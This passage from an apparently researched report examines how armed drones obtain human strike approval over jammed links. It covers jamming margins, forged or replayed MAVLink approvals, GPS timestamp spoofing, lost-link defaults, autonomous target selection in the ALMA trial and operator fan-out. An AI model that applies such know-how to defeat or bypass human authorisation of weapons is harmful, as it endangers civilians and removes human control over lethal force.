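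Generative compression sends even less data, but it is the riskiest method for this purpose. The sender transmits a little information about the image, and a model at the other end fills in the rest from what it has learned about pictures. *SDGIC* (2025) notes that early versions tended to invent plausible details that did not fit the original scene. When *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) pushed existing systems below their normal data rates, objects deformed or disappeared and the meaning of the scene changed. A supervisor can tell from a blurred picture that information is missing, but a generated picture could include a sharp launch tube that the camera never recorded.

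The system in Xu's *Semantics First, Pixels Later* (2026) sends no picture until the link has room for one. Software on the drone tracks people and vehicles. When it recognises an event the operator has asked about, it sends a record of what happened, where and when. These records average 25 bytes. Most of Xu's test questions concerned several people converging on one spot, which a still image can miss.

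Xu tested how useful the records were by having a language model answer multiple-choice questions about each scene. On the footage used to develop the system, the model got 74 per cent right with records that took up 0.13 kilobits per second, and 57 per cent with only the questions. Video analysed on the ground by the same tracking software needed about 100 kilobits per second to match the 74 per cent.

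The advantage disappeared on new footage, where the model got 61 per cent right with the drone software's records and 63 per cent with no information. It got 74 per cent right with records made from annotated tracks, so part of the problem was the tracking software, which found only 58 per cent of the events. A small onboard computer also could not keep up with the camera. In a simulation of the frame rate it could manage, the software found 28 per cent of events in the development footage, instead of 69 per cent.

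Adding a record of this kind to a snapshot would still take only about 25 more bytes. The supervisor would learn that three people had walked up to the truck 20 seconds earlier, but would have no way to check this. Xu's design also includes a record that means the software could not tell. Approval requests need something similar, because "no civilians detected" means little if trees blocked the view.

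### The size of an answer

The operator's answer can be short because it doesn't need to include a picture. Suppose it uses 16 bits to identify the drone, 32 for the request number, 8 for the decision and 32 for the time limit. MAVLink, a common protocol for small drones, adds 104 bits to protect against forgery, and a packet header might add another 96, for a total of 288 bits. Sending this takes about 6 milliseconds at 50 kilobits per second. Even at 100 bits per second, far too slow for speech, it takes just under three seconds.

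### Why slow messages get through

An ordinary radio signal concentrates its power in a narrow slice of the spectrum, where a jammer can concentrate its power too. USAFA ECE's *EP for Communications*, a US Air Force Academy course reading, explains the usual remedy, spread spectrum. In one version, the transmitter multiplies each bit of data by a long, fast sequence of pulses, or chips, that looks random. This spreads the signal over much more of the spectrum than the data needs. The receiver multiplies what it receives by the same sequence, so the chips of the real message line up and add together. The jammer's signal doesn't match the sequence, so the same step spreads it into weak background noise.

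In the other version, frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver jump together between channels on a secret schedule. A jammer that cannot follow them has to divide its power among all the channels.

A slow message has more chips for each bit, so the receiver can add up more signal before it decides between a one and a zero. Engineers measure the advantage as processing gain, in decibels:

processing gain = 10 log₁₀ (bandwidth ÷ data rate)

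Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power. The jamming margin is how much stronger than the signal a jammer can be before the link fails. *EW 102*, a textbook on electronic warfare, calculates it by taking the processing gain and subtracting the losses from imperfect equipment and the signal-to-noise ratio the receiver needs. The table assumes a radio band 20 megahertz wide, losses of 2 decibels and a required signal-to-noise ratio of 12, the figure in Ghashghai's study.

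| Traffic | Data rate | Processing gain | Jamming margin | What the receiver can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live video | 5 Mbit/s | 6 dB | −8 dB | The signal must be about 6 times stronger than the jammer |
| Request with a snapshot | 50 kbit/s | 26 dB | 12 dB | The jammer can be about 16 times stronger than the signal |
| Answer | 100 bit/s | 53 dB | 39 dB | The jammer can be about 8,000 times stronger than the signal |

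Replacing video with snapshots therefore gains 20 decibels. To cancel this gain, the enemy needs 100 times the jamming power or a jammer at one-tenth the distance, since in open air a signal's power falls with the square of distance. The operator's answer gains a further 27 decibels, so jamming it takes about 500 times as much power as jamming the snapshot.

Engineers were trading data rate for protection against jamming long before CODE. Campbell, Palo and Poole (1980), in *A Data Link Design with a Variable Data Rate*, described a link for uncrewed aircraft and guided weapons. Their organisation, MITRE, had already worked on a link with up to 63 decibels of processing gain at 50 to 200 bits per second. The new design could send control messages at 61 to 981 bits per second and compressed video at 36 to 575 kilobits per second. They observed that controllers generally don't need to send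 video to the vehicle. An approval can therefore be much harder to jam than the evidence it is based on.

Campbell and colleagues estimated that the parts for each vehicle's jam-resistant radio would cost close to $10,000 at 1980 prices, even if 10,000 were ordered. The transmitter was the most expensive part. Large aircraft have also traded data rate for resistance to jamming, though to a lesser degree. Ghashghai describes a family of military data links that drop from about 270 megabits per second to 10 under jamming and gain about 14 decibels of resistance.

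The calculation also somewhat overstates how hard the link is to jam. Campbell and colleagues assumed that the jammer had a fixed average power and had to cover the whole band all the time. An enemy who learns the chip sequence or can predict the hops doesn't have to cover it all. Processing gain also can't protect a signal that is too weak to begin with. GPS uses spread spectrum, and its receivers can recover a signal fainter than their own background noise, yet jammers still drown it out.

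A wider band would also help, if armed forces could get one. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in 2014 that a DARPA research programme aimed for a link 10 gigahertz wide, 500 times the band in the table, with more than 40 decibels of gain from coding. By the formula above, it could carry a megabit per second, enough for modest video, with 40 decibels of gain. But only 1.4 per cent of the spectrum up to 300 gigahertz was reserved exclusively for the US government.

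### Which message fails first?

Suppose the drone is 50 kilometres from the supervisor, and both have radios as powerful as the enemy's jammer, with simple antennas and a clear line of sight. The margins in the table then imply that the jammer can stop live video from within about 126 kilometres of the supervisor's antenna, and a snapshot from within about 13 kilometres. To stop the supervisor's answer, it has to be within about 560 metres of the drone.

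A jammer 5 kilometres from the drone and about 50 from the supervisor would therefore cut off the video but leave both the request and the answer working. This is the best case for deferral. If the jammer has 100 times the power of the radios, all the jamming distances grow tenfold. From the same position, it would then block the snapshot. It would also block the answer, because the drone is within the new limit of 5.6 kilometres.

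The evidence usually fails first, because it has the smaller margin. The answer fails first when the jammer is more than about 22 times as far from the supervisor as from the drone, or when hills or the horizon shield the supervisor's antenna from the jammer. Drones often fly close to jammers while their supervisors stay well back, so the evidence will sometimes reach the supervisor when the answer can't reach the drone.

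In the more usual case, the link could still carry the supervisor's answer but is too slow for pictures, so the supervisor has little to base the answer on. The drone could slow its transmission and send only text, perhaps a label, a position and a confidence level. At 100 bits per second, 50 bytes of text takes four seconds to send, whereas a 15-kilobyte picture takes 20 minutes.

Packet loss also affects a picture more than a single-packet answer. A 15-kilobyte snapshot fills 59 packets of up to 256 bytes. If the link loses one packet in five at random, the answer arrives four times out of five, but the chance that all 59 picture packets arrive on the first attempt is about two in a million. The drone therefore has to send extra packets or wait for the supervisor's computer to list the missing ones. Losing a fifth of the packets barely affected the score from Xu's tiny records, because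 each record was usable without the others.

### Hiding, aiming and relaying

Jamming targets the receiver, as Ghashghai points out, but an enemy can also listen for the transmitter. A drone can stay silent while it waits for an answer, but to send a snapshot it has to transmit for a few seconds, possibly over enemy territory, and the enemy can use the signal to locate it. Ghashghai calculates that an enemy could detect some transmissions of around a megabit per second from more than 100 kilometres away.

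Short bursts make the drone harder to find. In one example in the RAND study, cutting a message from ten seconds to ten milliseconds meant the signal had to be about 15 decibels, or 30 times, stronger for the listener to notice it. *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat*, a Mobility Engineering Technology article presenting the drone maker General Atomics' view of future air combat, describes uncrewed aircraft that transmit in bursts only when they have something to report, with a human authorising them to fire.

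But sending data in bursts reduces protection against jamming. To fit the 288-bit answer into ten milliseconds, the radio has to send at 28.8 kilobits per second instead of 100 bits per second. The lost processing gain weakens its protection by almost 25 decibels unless the transmitter raises its power. A 15-kilobyte snapshot would need 12 megabits per second, which is more than a low-bandwidth link can carry. A quick message is harder to detect but easier to jam than a slow one, and the drone has to select between them, possibly without data on which threat it faces.

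Directional antennas can make a link harder to jam and its transmissions harder to detect. They concentrate a signal towards the intended receiver, and some can also be adjusted to pick up very little from the direction of a jammer. Ghashghai estimated that this adjustment could suppress jamming by a further 20 to 60 decibels, depending on the number of jammers and how the aircraft moves. However, it does not hide the antenna's own transmissions, and any beam leaks some signal to the sides. Size and weight are also problems for small drones. The study's weight estimate for a 250-element array, including its controller and power supply, was 45 pounds (about 20 kilograms).

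Radio jammers do not affect laser links, which have very narrow beams. Navy SBIR's *Air Vehicle Communication in a Denied Environment* (2014) invited proposals for such links, along with wideband radio, for the F/A-18 and F-35. But clouds and rain absorb the light, and Ghashghai recommended lasers mainly above 12 kilometres, where there are few clouds. Two aircraft sharing a laser link also have to keep the beam on each other while they manoeuvre and vibrate.

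Relay aircraft help because short links are harder to jam than long ones. Tousley, whose office ran CODE, told Scharre that jamming a link over 1,000 miles is quite different from jamming one between two missiles 300 metres apart. With the same radios in open air, a signal would arrive almost 30 million times stronger over 300 metres than over 1,000 miles. In General Atomics' scenario, the aircraft fly in a column many miles long, and one at the back, outside the jammed area, keeps a satellite link open for the rest.

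The enemy can find and shoot down a relay, and each extra hop is another place where the message can fail. If three hops each work 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the whole chain works about half the time.

Satellites can connect a drone to a supervisor on another continent without a chain of aircraft. But a satellite's position is predictable, its signal is faint on arrival, and a jammer on the ground can also target the satellite's receiver. In *Beyond SATCOM*, written for the US Army, Logan and Heck (2026) warn that commercial satellite links are vulnerable to jamming, false signals and cyber intrusion, and they recommend having tactical radios as well. Because an answer is so small, a supervisor could send it by radio, relay and satellite at once, though duplicating a snapshot this way is much harder.

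### An approval that works only once

Jamming can only delay or prevent a strike by a drone that waits for permission, but a forged approval could cause one. The drone therefore has to verify that an approval came from its supervisor, applies to this target and is still valid. Encryption alone is not enough, because an enemy can record an encrypted approval and retransmit it later without being able to read it.

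*Message Signing (Authentication)* describes how MAVLink, a real drone protocol, authenticates messages. The drone and the ground station share a secret key. The sender combines the key with the message and a timestamp, runs the result through a function that is impractical to reverse, and attaches the first 48 bits of the output. The receiver does the same calculation and discards the message if the results differ. Someone without the key has one chance in about 280 trillion of guessing the 48 bits correctly. At three seconds per attempt, trying every possibility would take more than 20 million years.

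The timestamp is meant to stop replays. A MAVLink receiver rejects a message if its timestamp is earlier than that of the last message from the same source over the same link, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock. But a target can move a long way in a minute; a truck at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost 670 metres.

A signature proves only who sent the message and that nobody has altered it. If a drone has sent two requests and the answer just says "approved", the answer doesn't show which request the supervisor meant, and a delayed answer about the first target might release a weapon against the second. The signed part of the answer therefore has to include the request number. If the drone changes the target or moves the aim point by more than a set distance, it should have to send a new request. The request needs a signature too, or an enemy could send the supervisor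 a false picture with a friendly unit's coordinates.

Clocks are a weak point, since many drones get the time from GPS. *Timestamp Manipulation-Based GPS Spoofing Attacks on the MAVLink 2.0 Protocol* describes how an attacker can manipulate this time without the secret key. If false signals push the drone's clock forward by more than a minute, for example, genuine approvals can look too old. Restarting can cause the opposite problem, making a recorded message look new until the drone gets the correct time. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the documentation for a widely used autopilot, the stored timestamp typically goes back to an old value when someone pulls out the battery.

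A drone that requests each approval can avoid most of this. It puts a fresh random number in the request, and the supervisor's computer includes that number in the signed answer. A recording of an earlier approval contains the wrong number, so the drone can reject it even if its clock is wrong. The drone can also time the approval with an internal stopwatch that starts when it takes the picture, so it doesn't need to know the date.

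The key is harder to protect. PX4 warns that anyone who has the drone's memory card can read the key from it, and armed drones often come down in enemy territory. If each drone has its own key, an enemy who recovers one could forge approvals only for that drone, which is already lost. Public-key signatures are another option, because they let the drone check an approval without holding the key needed to create one. But they can be too big for a slow link. A developer in the forum thread *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2* gives 4,627 bytes for a signature meant to withstand quantum computers at the highest standard security level, compared with 40 bytes of overhead for a shared-key method. At 100 bits per second, the first takes more than six minutes to send and the second about three seconds.

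The time limit matters most after the supervisor has approved the strike. If the link breaks before approval, the drone can't strike, but if it breaks afterwards, the supervisor can't cancel the strike when, for instance, a bus pulls up beside the launcher. An approval that expires will stop the drone even if the cancellation never arrives.

A short time limit on approvals is safer for bystanders, but more good approvals expire before they arrive. Suppose an approval expires one minute after the drone takes the picture. The picture takes 3 seconds to arrive and the supervisor studies it for 20, which leaves 37 seconds to send the answer. If each attempt takes 3 seconds and only one in five gets through, the supervisor's computer can try 12 times, and about 7 per cent of approvals will arrive too late. Halving the limit to 30 seconds would leave time for just two attempts, and nearly two-thirds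 of approvals would arrive too late.

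## What should a vehicle do when no answer comes?

Suppose a drone has found the rocket launcher in the wooded valley, sent its approval request and received no reply. The supervisor may be busy looking at another drone's picture. A hill may be blocking the radio signal, or the enemy may have jammed it or shot down the relay. The drone usually can't tell which of these has happened, so its programmers have to choose a lost-link behaviour that is tolerable in every case.

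A default must specify what happens to the weapon and, separately, how the vehicle moves. Under the first five defaults in the table, the vehicle holds fire, and only its movement differs.

| Default | Lost if the silence is brief | Lost if it is permanent | Lost if the enemy causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (land, hover or drift) | Some time, or the whole mission if the vehicle can't restart | The target and probably the vehicle | The enemy decides where vehicles stop, and may capture them |
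| Wait nearby | A little fuel | The target, and the drone too if it waits past the fuel it needs to get home | The enemy only has to jam until the fuel runs low, and can shoot at circling drones meanwhile |
| Return | The target, since the drone leaves just before contact resumes | The target, but the force keeps the drone | A jammer clears the area of drones without firing a shot |
| Continue unarmed tasks | Almost nothing | The target, and any findings the drone can't bring back | Strikes stop, though searching continues |
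| Move to regain contact | Sight of the target, for an unnecessary trip | Fuel and time, then the target | The enemy can guess the drone's route and wait along it |
| Attack under prior authorisation | The supervisor's chance to refuse, perhaps seconds before contact resumes | The chance to refuse | The enemy can set off attacks, including attacks on decoys |

Programmers can also chain these responses, for example by having the drone circle for five minutes, climb for a better signal and then fly home.

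How far the drone has to move, and for how long, depends on which message failed. The strong jammer from the last section has 100 times the power of the radios and sits 5 kilometres from a drone that is 50 kilometres from its supervisor. If the supervisor has the request and only the answer is missing, the drone has to back away from the jammer by a little over half a kilometre, which takes about half a minute at 20 metres per second. If the snapshot never arrived, the drone has to come within about 20 kilometres of the supervisor to send it, a 25-minute flight each way. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be more than 30 kilometres away by the time the drone gets back. The drone can't determine which message failed, because the jammer would also block a receipt from the supervisor's computer, so it makes sense to try the short move first.

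### Boats that stopped

Two US Navy tests in 2025 suggest that stopping is not the safest default. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen uncrewed boats failed during a test off California in May. Their software, made by Anduril, rejected commands and put the boats into idle as a fail-safe, which left them motionless and a hazard to the other vessels taking part. Reuters reported that in another test off California that summer, one uncrewed boat stalled and a second ran into its side and vaulted over its deck.

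The press accounts attribute these failures to faulty software and, in the collision, also to human error. Neither was a test of jamming, but jamming could make the hazard worse because every boat that shares the default might stop at the same time, in a place the enemy chose. A stationary boat is also an easy target and, if armed, worth towing away.

A better design would stop the attack but let the boat keep moving. The boat could still steer around other vessels and go to an agreed holding area, since neither requires a link. Aircraft have a similar problem, because a small attack drone may have no safe way to land with a live warhead. "Return" can then mean bringing an explosive back towards the people who launched it.

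### Two drones with the same screen

Imagine two drones that are identical up to the moment they request approval. Both send the same picture to the same screen and wait 30 seconds for an answer. If none arrives, drone A keeps holding fire and drone B attacks.

While the link works well, the supervisor would notice no difference between Drone A and Drone B. On the bad link from the last section, about 64 per cent of answers miss a 30-second limit, so Drone A misses about 64 per cent of the strikes its supervisor approved. Drone B carries out all the approved strikes, but also about 64 per cent of the strikes its supervisor refused.

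Drone B has an approval step, but it is in effect a fully autonomous weapon with a 30-second delay. Enemy jamming determines how often the supervisor's refusal gets through in time. The default is therefore a better guide to a system's behavior than the approval screen, and a demonstration over a good link can't show which kind of drone it is.

A drone's own users can also cut the link. Small Wars Journal (2026) relays Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of a test in which ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without any human input. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the account. If a rule lets drones attack whenever they lose contact, a unit in a hurry can switch off the radio and attack without approval while still following the rule.

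A serious argument for drone B is that a drone that attacks when no answer comes removes the enemy's reward for jamming. Jamming might even become risky for an enemy who has parked a launcher beside a hospital, because it stops the supervisor from seeing the hospital and refusing the strike. But the patients, who had no say in the jamming, bear that risk too.

US policy leans towards drone A because the directive has a rule about breaking off or seeking more input. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) classes this rule as direct human control.

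However, as with the Switchblade's final dive, a drone that attacks without contact is not always fully autonomous. The AI Incident Database describes a Ukrainian attack on a building in Borysivka, after Russian jammers had stopped earlier attempts. A pilot known as Lipa steered a drone called a Bumblebee into position. A colleague compared the camera's picture with a digital map and agreed that they had found the right building. Lipa then flipped a switch, and the drone flew the final descent without further guidance. People had chosen the building moments earlier and it could not move, so they lost little control when they lost contact. If they had instead told the drone to hit any occupied building in the village, flipping the switch would have let the drone choose the target.

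### Bombers that turned back

The US Air Force faced a version of this problem in the 1950s. Its Strategic Air Command expected only a short warning of a Soviet nuclear attack, and the warning might be false. The bombers could be destroyed if they stayed on the ground, but if they took off with orders to attack, a radar fault could start a nuclear war.

A 1956 RAND report by Albert Wohlstetter, Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's*, recommended a procedure that became known as "fail-safe" and later as "positive control". Bombers would take off on a doubtful warning and fly towards their targets, but only as far as a set point outside Soviet territory. They would turn back unless they received a coded order to proceed, so a bomber would return home if its radio broke, its frequency was jammed or the warning was a false alarm.

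This default suited its purpose because going on by mistake was far worse than turning back by mistake. A bomber that went on might kill hundreds of thousands of people and bring a nuclear attack in return. Turning back wasted a flight and weakened the retaliation, but many other bombers were also meant to take part, and the one that turned back remained available for another mission. When the Soviet Union complained about the flights at the UN Security Council in April 1958, American officials could point to the turn-back rule in their defence.

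The weakness was that an enemy could prevent retaliation by blocking the order. The Air Force responded mainly by adding more ways to send it. From 1961 it kept a command aircraft, known as Looking Glass, in the air around the clock with a general on board, so that the order could still be sent if the headquarters on the ground was destroyed.

President Eisenhower's government also planned for losing contact with the President. Instructions from the late 1950s, since declassified, gave certain senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to get his decision. A bomber crew that received no order to attack had to turn back, but a commander who could not reach the President might be allowed to give that order. Someone who looked only at the crew's default would overestimate how much depended on the President's approval. The same is true of a drone that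 always waits for its supervisor's approval, if the supervisor has orders to approve every strike once contact with headquarters is lost.

Keeping armed aircraft in the air on alert was also dangerous. B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, and both accidents scattered plutonium. The Air Force ended the routine alert flights after the Thule crash.

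The bombers differed from drones in ways that weaken the comparison. A single order could release the entire bomber force, and nobody needed a picture from each aircraft before sending it. A drone's supervisor needs separate evidence for each truck. The bombers also had fixed targets, such as airfields, which would still be there if the order came an hour late. They waited outside enemy territory, while a drone often waits above the enemy's jammers. Each bomber also had a crew who could notice that something was wrong.

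The stakes also differ. If a drone holds fire, an enemy launcher that escapes may be firing at friendly troops ten minutes later. One mistaken strike on a lorry is terrible for the people in it but does far less harm than a nuclear war, so commanders will find it much harder to accept a default that always favours restraint. The usual compromise is prior authorisation.

### What permission in advance covers

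A team at the British Army's *Strength in swarms* trial in 2026 compared controlling a drone swarm to giving a soldier orders before the action starts. A patrol without a working radio can still carry out its orders. But a soldier who arrives to find a village fair can see that the orders no longer make sense, whereas a drone can apply only the limits its programmers and commander thought to include, usually on area, target type and time.

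An area limit is the easiest to write. The commander draws a shape on a map, and the drone may attack only inside it. This protects everyone outside the shape, provided the drone has its own position right. If false satellite signals shift its estimated position by 500 metres, the area where it will actually attack also shifts by 500 metres, perhaps into the next village.

Inside the shape, the protection fades as vehicles move. If the launcher can drive at speed *v* in any direction, then after time *t* it could be anywhere in a circle of area

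*A* = π(*vt*)²

At 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 35 square kilometres after five minutes and 560 after 20, because the area grows with the square of the delay. Roads and woods make the real figure smaller, but the number of farm lorries the drone might confuse with the launcher grows roughly in proportion to the area. If the commander keeps the area small instead, the chance grows with the delay that the launcher has left it and something else has driven in.

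An old permission to strike can be wrong even when the target is a building. After a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, former military officials blamed people rather than AI, pointing to outdated data that people had supplied to the Pentagon's Maven targeting platform, according to Air Force Times. Matviyuk, who has had to decide how much AI to use in semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, had no inside knowledge of the strike but thought it was almost certainly aimed at given coordinates, and that the main problem was how close the military site was to the school. Under either explanation, a weapon that flies accurately to an authorised point does not correct a mistake about what is there.

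Limiting the type of target does not fully solve this. The drone checks what it sees before it attacks, but the check gets less reliable as the scene changes, even if the software's error rates stay the same. Suppose the software recognises 90 per cent of launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of lorries for launchers. The area contains 20 lorries and, at first, certainly one launcher. On average the software will flag 0.9 real launchers and 0.2 lorries, so 82 per cent of its detections are right. Once there is only a one-in-ten chance that the launcher is still there, it will flag an average of 0.09 real launchers and 0.2 lorries, so only 31 per cent of its detections are right. The software's confidence score for each picture could be the same in both cases.

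Limits on target type work best where little else resembles the target. Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor* (2026) describes the first public demonstration of a half-kilogram interceptor from Sweden's Nordic Air Defence. The interceptor is built to shoot down drones and operates autonomously by default, with an optional data link. Attacking without contacting an operator is easier to justify against enemy drones because they have nobody on board. The interceptor could still hit a friendly drone that crosses its path, and falling debris could hurt people on the ground.

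In July 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), the drone independently selected and struck a petrol station. Kruta's *Drone Guided Fully By AI Kills Three Civilians* describes a larger human role. Operators enter a general target, such as a particular building, a military base or a petrol station, and this drone was reportedly trying to reach a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded. If so, people had authorised a strike on a kind of place where civilians are nearly always present. Even a perfect recognition system would have made little difference, since it would have guided the drone to a petrol station with people at it.

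A type label also leaves out facts that change a target's legal protection without changing its shape. For example, a tank's crew may be surrendering, or an ambulance may have pulled up beside it.

Time limits are meant to contain these problems. They work like the expiry of an ordinary approval but last longer, because the drone may have to fly for an hour before it finds anything. The right length depends on the target. Permission to destroy a bridge may still be justified after a day, but permission to destroy the launcher may be out of date in ten minutes, so a single time limit for the whole mission will be too long for some targets or too short for others.

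Changes that the commander learns about after contact breaks are the hardest to cover. Friendly troops may enter the area early, or a ceasefire may begin at noon. The commander can no longer withdraw the permission, so it should expire before any planned event of this kind. The permission cannot cover events that nobody expected.

The three limits also interact. The Wall Street Journal described, and Firstpost relayed, a nighttime attack in 2025 in which three Ukrainian drones received a target zone and worked out together when and how to strike. Although a person set the zone, how much the drones decided depends on what it contained. They chose little more than the timing if it held one Russian position that a person had already identified, but almost everything if it was a square kilometre of mixed woods and farms.

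### A Swedish drone and its map

A trial in Sweden in January 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell what a person authorised. The drone, BAE Systems' ALMA, relied on a human-drawn map, Amir reported that September in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026). According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), which relays more of Amir's report, people set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it. The drone then flew over a test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge.

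The software came from Scaleout, a Swedish company that has taken part in DIANA, NATO's programme for developing technology with both civilian and military uses. ALMA is a concept that BAE Systems Bofors presented that January and is developing with start-ups, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *how the industrial giants will scale up*.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the maker's own account, appears to describe the same demonstration, at Karlskoga, but it names the drone as an Airolit S1 and mentions no human-drawn map. It lists three types of target (missile launch vehicles, command vehicles and radar vehicles), none of which is an engineering vehicle. The testers may have used an engineering vehicle to stand in for a launcher, which would be normal in a trial. In that case, the drone's success shows that it could find the stand-in, but doesn't show that it could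 tell a launcher from other heavy vehicles.

Scaleout describes how the drone chose its target. Software kept an up-to-date list of detected objects and scored each one by its class, the number of sightings and the confidence of the detection. The drone targeted the object with the highest score, and could switch to a more valuable one that came into view later without an operator's involvement. If it lost sight of its target, it flew to the last known position and kept looking, then steered towards it after detecting it again with enough confidence. The position estimates settled to within one or two metres of the true location.

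Each of these features makes a prior authorisation harder to rely on. A drone that can switch targets in flight needs permission to strike a whole category of targets. A drone that flies to a target's remembered position may find a similar vehicle there. Scaleout describes a confidence threshold for resuming the chase but no test that the vehicle is the same one. The software records when it last detected the target, which Scaleout presents as part of the basis for deciding whether to continue. A commander could use that record to set a time limit for each target, which would suit a moving launcher much better than one limit for the mission.

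If there was a map, it would set the area limit. How much it limited the drone depends on when the software checked it. If the software compared the target's position with the boundary only when the drone first chose the target, the drone could chase a vehicle out of the area. A second check just before releasing the charge would prevent a strike there.

The trial also did not test what a vehicle does when no answer comes. Scaleout describes a mission with no network connection and no operator in the loop during the pursuit, but InternetUA reports that a pilot was on standby and the link worked throughout. Both accounts can be right, because the software may not have used the link. The pilot could presumably have stepped in, which would put the pilot on the loop.

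Scaleout designed the parts of the system to run separately, so that users can set the level of autonomy to suit the mission and the rules of engagement. The drone can be set to search without starting an attack, store what it finds, and share it with other drones and the ground station whenever a link opens. A drone with that setting that lost contact over the valley would keep searching and request a decision on the launcher later, whereas with the setting used at Karlskoga it would attack the launcher.

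## How many vehicles can one person supervise when answers arrive late?

An approval can be late even without jamming, because the supervisor may still be studying another drone's picture. Each added drone makes this more likely. Engineers call the number of vehicles one person can supervise effectively "fan-out", and they usually estimate it from two durations, neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Olsen and Goodrich used it as their measure of a robot's autonomy in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get the vehicle working acceptably again.

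While one vehicle works through its neglect time (NT), the person can attend to NT ÷ IT others, where IT is the interaction time. Adding back the first vehicle gives the formula:

fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used a close relative of it, based on how long a robot stays active after an instruction.

Suppose a drone searches for 540 seconds between approval requests, and the supervisor takes 20 seconds to decide on each one. The formula gives 28 drones, far more than the six that DARPA wanted one person to command in CODE.

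But 28 decisions of 20 seconds each take 560 seconds, exactly one drone's full cycle. The supervisor would have to work without a pause, and no two drones could ever make a request at the same time. Studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell, who later extended the formula, found that operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In this example, that limit allows 19 drones.

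Requests also bunch up. The table uses the same averages, but search and decision times vary randomly (with exponential distributions, the standard assumption in queueing theory).

| Drones | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before the supervisor opens a request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 9 seconds |
| 20 | 68% | 31 seconds |
| 28 | 88% | 75 seconds |

If approvals expire one minute after the drone takes the picture, as in the earlier example, many of the requests from a group of 28 drones would expire before the supervisor opened them. This would rarely happen with ten drones.

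### Four aircraft and twelve people

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits an average of 40 seconds for attention, the estimate falls from 28 drones to 10. These waits are separate from any delay on the radio link, and occur because the operator is busy with another drone or has not noticed that this one needs attention.

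To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine were officers or trainee officers, and nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated drones on real missions. The aircraft flew planned routes to planned targets, while the participants dealt with unexpected events, changed routes and, at three of the four levels of automation, gave the commands to arm and fire.

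The simplest level showed the schedule as a table of text, and the next showed it as a coloured timeline. The third level also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. At the highest level, the software armed and fired by itself unless the participant stopped it within 30 seconds.

Lost awareness caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Some participants forgot to arm and fire, leaving an aircraft circling near its target. A drone that needs approval would also be left waiting if its supervisor forgot about it.

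Estimates of how many aircraft one person could handle fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the level of automation, when the waits were included. Participants who received scheduling advice had particular trouble because they spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed attention. Software that ranks approval requests or suggests a better search plan could distract a supervisor in the same way.

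The 36 per cent drop came at the highest level of automation, an on-the-loop design in which the software fired unless someone stopped it. This reduced the loss of capacity but did not eliminate it. But an aircraft that the supervisor overlooks fires instead of waiting, so a larger fan-out may partly reflect strikes that nobody examined.

These percentages are rough. Only three people used each level of automation, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time to fit a strike into half an hour. The formula also arguably overstates the effect of queues, because one aircraft waits while the operator works on another, and that work already counts as interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell meant the formula to give an upper limit rather than an exact number.

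The order in which the supervisor answers requests also matters. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme argue in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that neglect time and interaction time are too crude to predict how a team will behave. Their model adds the time an operator takes to choose the next vehicle, and how the operator chooses it. A supervisor who answers requests in order of arrival might spend 20 seconds on a fixed target such as a bridge while a rocket launcher drives away.

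### How many drones in practice?

Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which one person controlled 1 to 12 aircraft, depending on how much the aircraft did by themselves. *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms* cites research in which people's performance dropped once they had to control more than six or seven objects individually.

People's own estimates are similar. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators thought they could manage an average of 6.83 drones on their own and 7.54 with software that recommended what to do next. These figures measure confidence, and people can overestimate how many drones they would supervise well.

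A more recent experiment, *FleetScape* (2026), measured performance as pilots used a mixed-reality map to supervise 5, 10 and 15 drones on an inspection task while satellite navigation failed from time to time. Each drone completed slightly less inspection when pilots supervised 10 drones instead of 5, and the drop from 10 to 15 was larger. Yet the pilots' scores for perceiving the mission's progress rose from 0.65 with 5 drones to 0.80 with 15. Following the whole mission better while getting less out of each drone would be a poor trade for strike approvals, because the supervisor has to judge a particular target, such as a truck, correctly.

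None of these numbers is a general limit. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that a universal figure is impractical because fan-out varies so much with the task, the controls and the vehicles' behaviour. For example, the same group may make one request an hour while searching empty desert and one a minute over a busy road.

### One hundred robots in a training town

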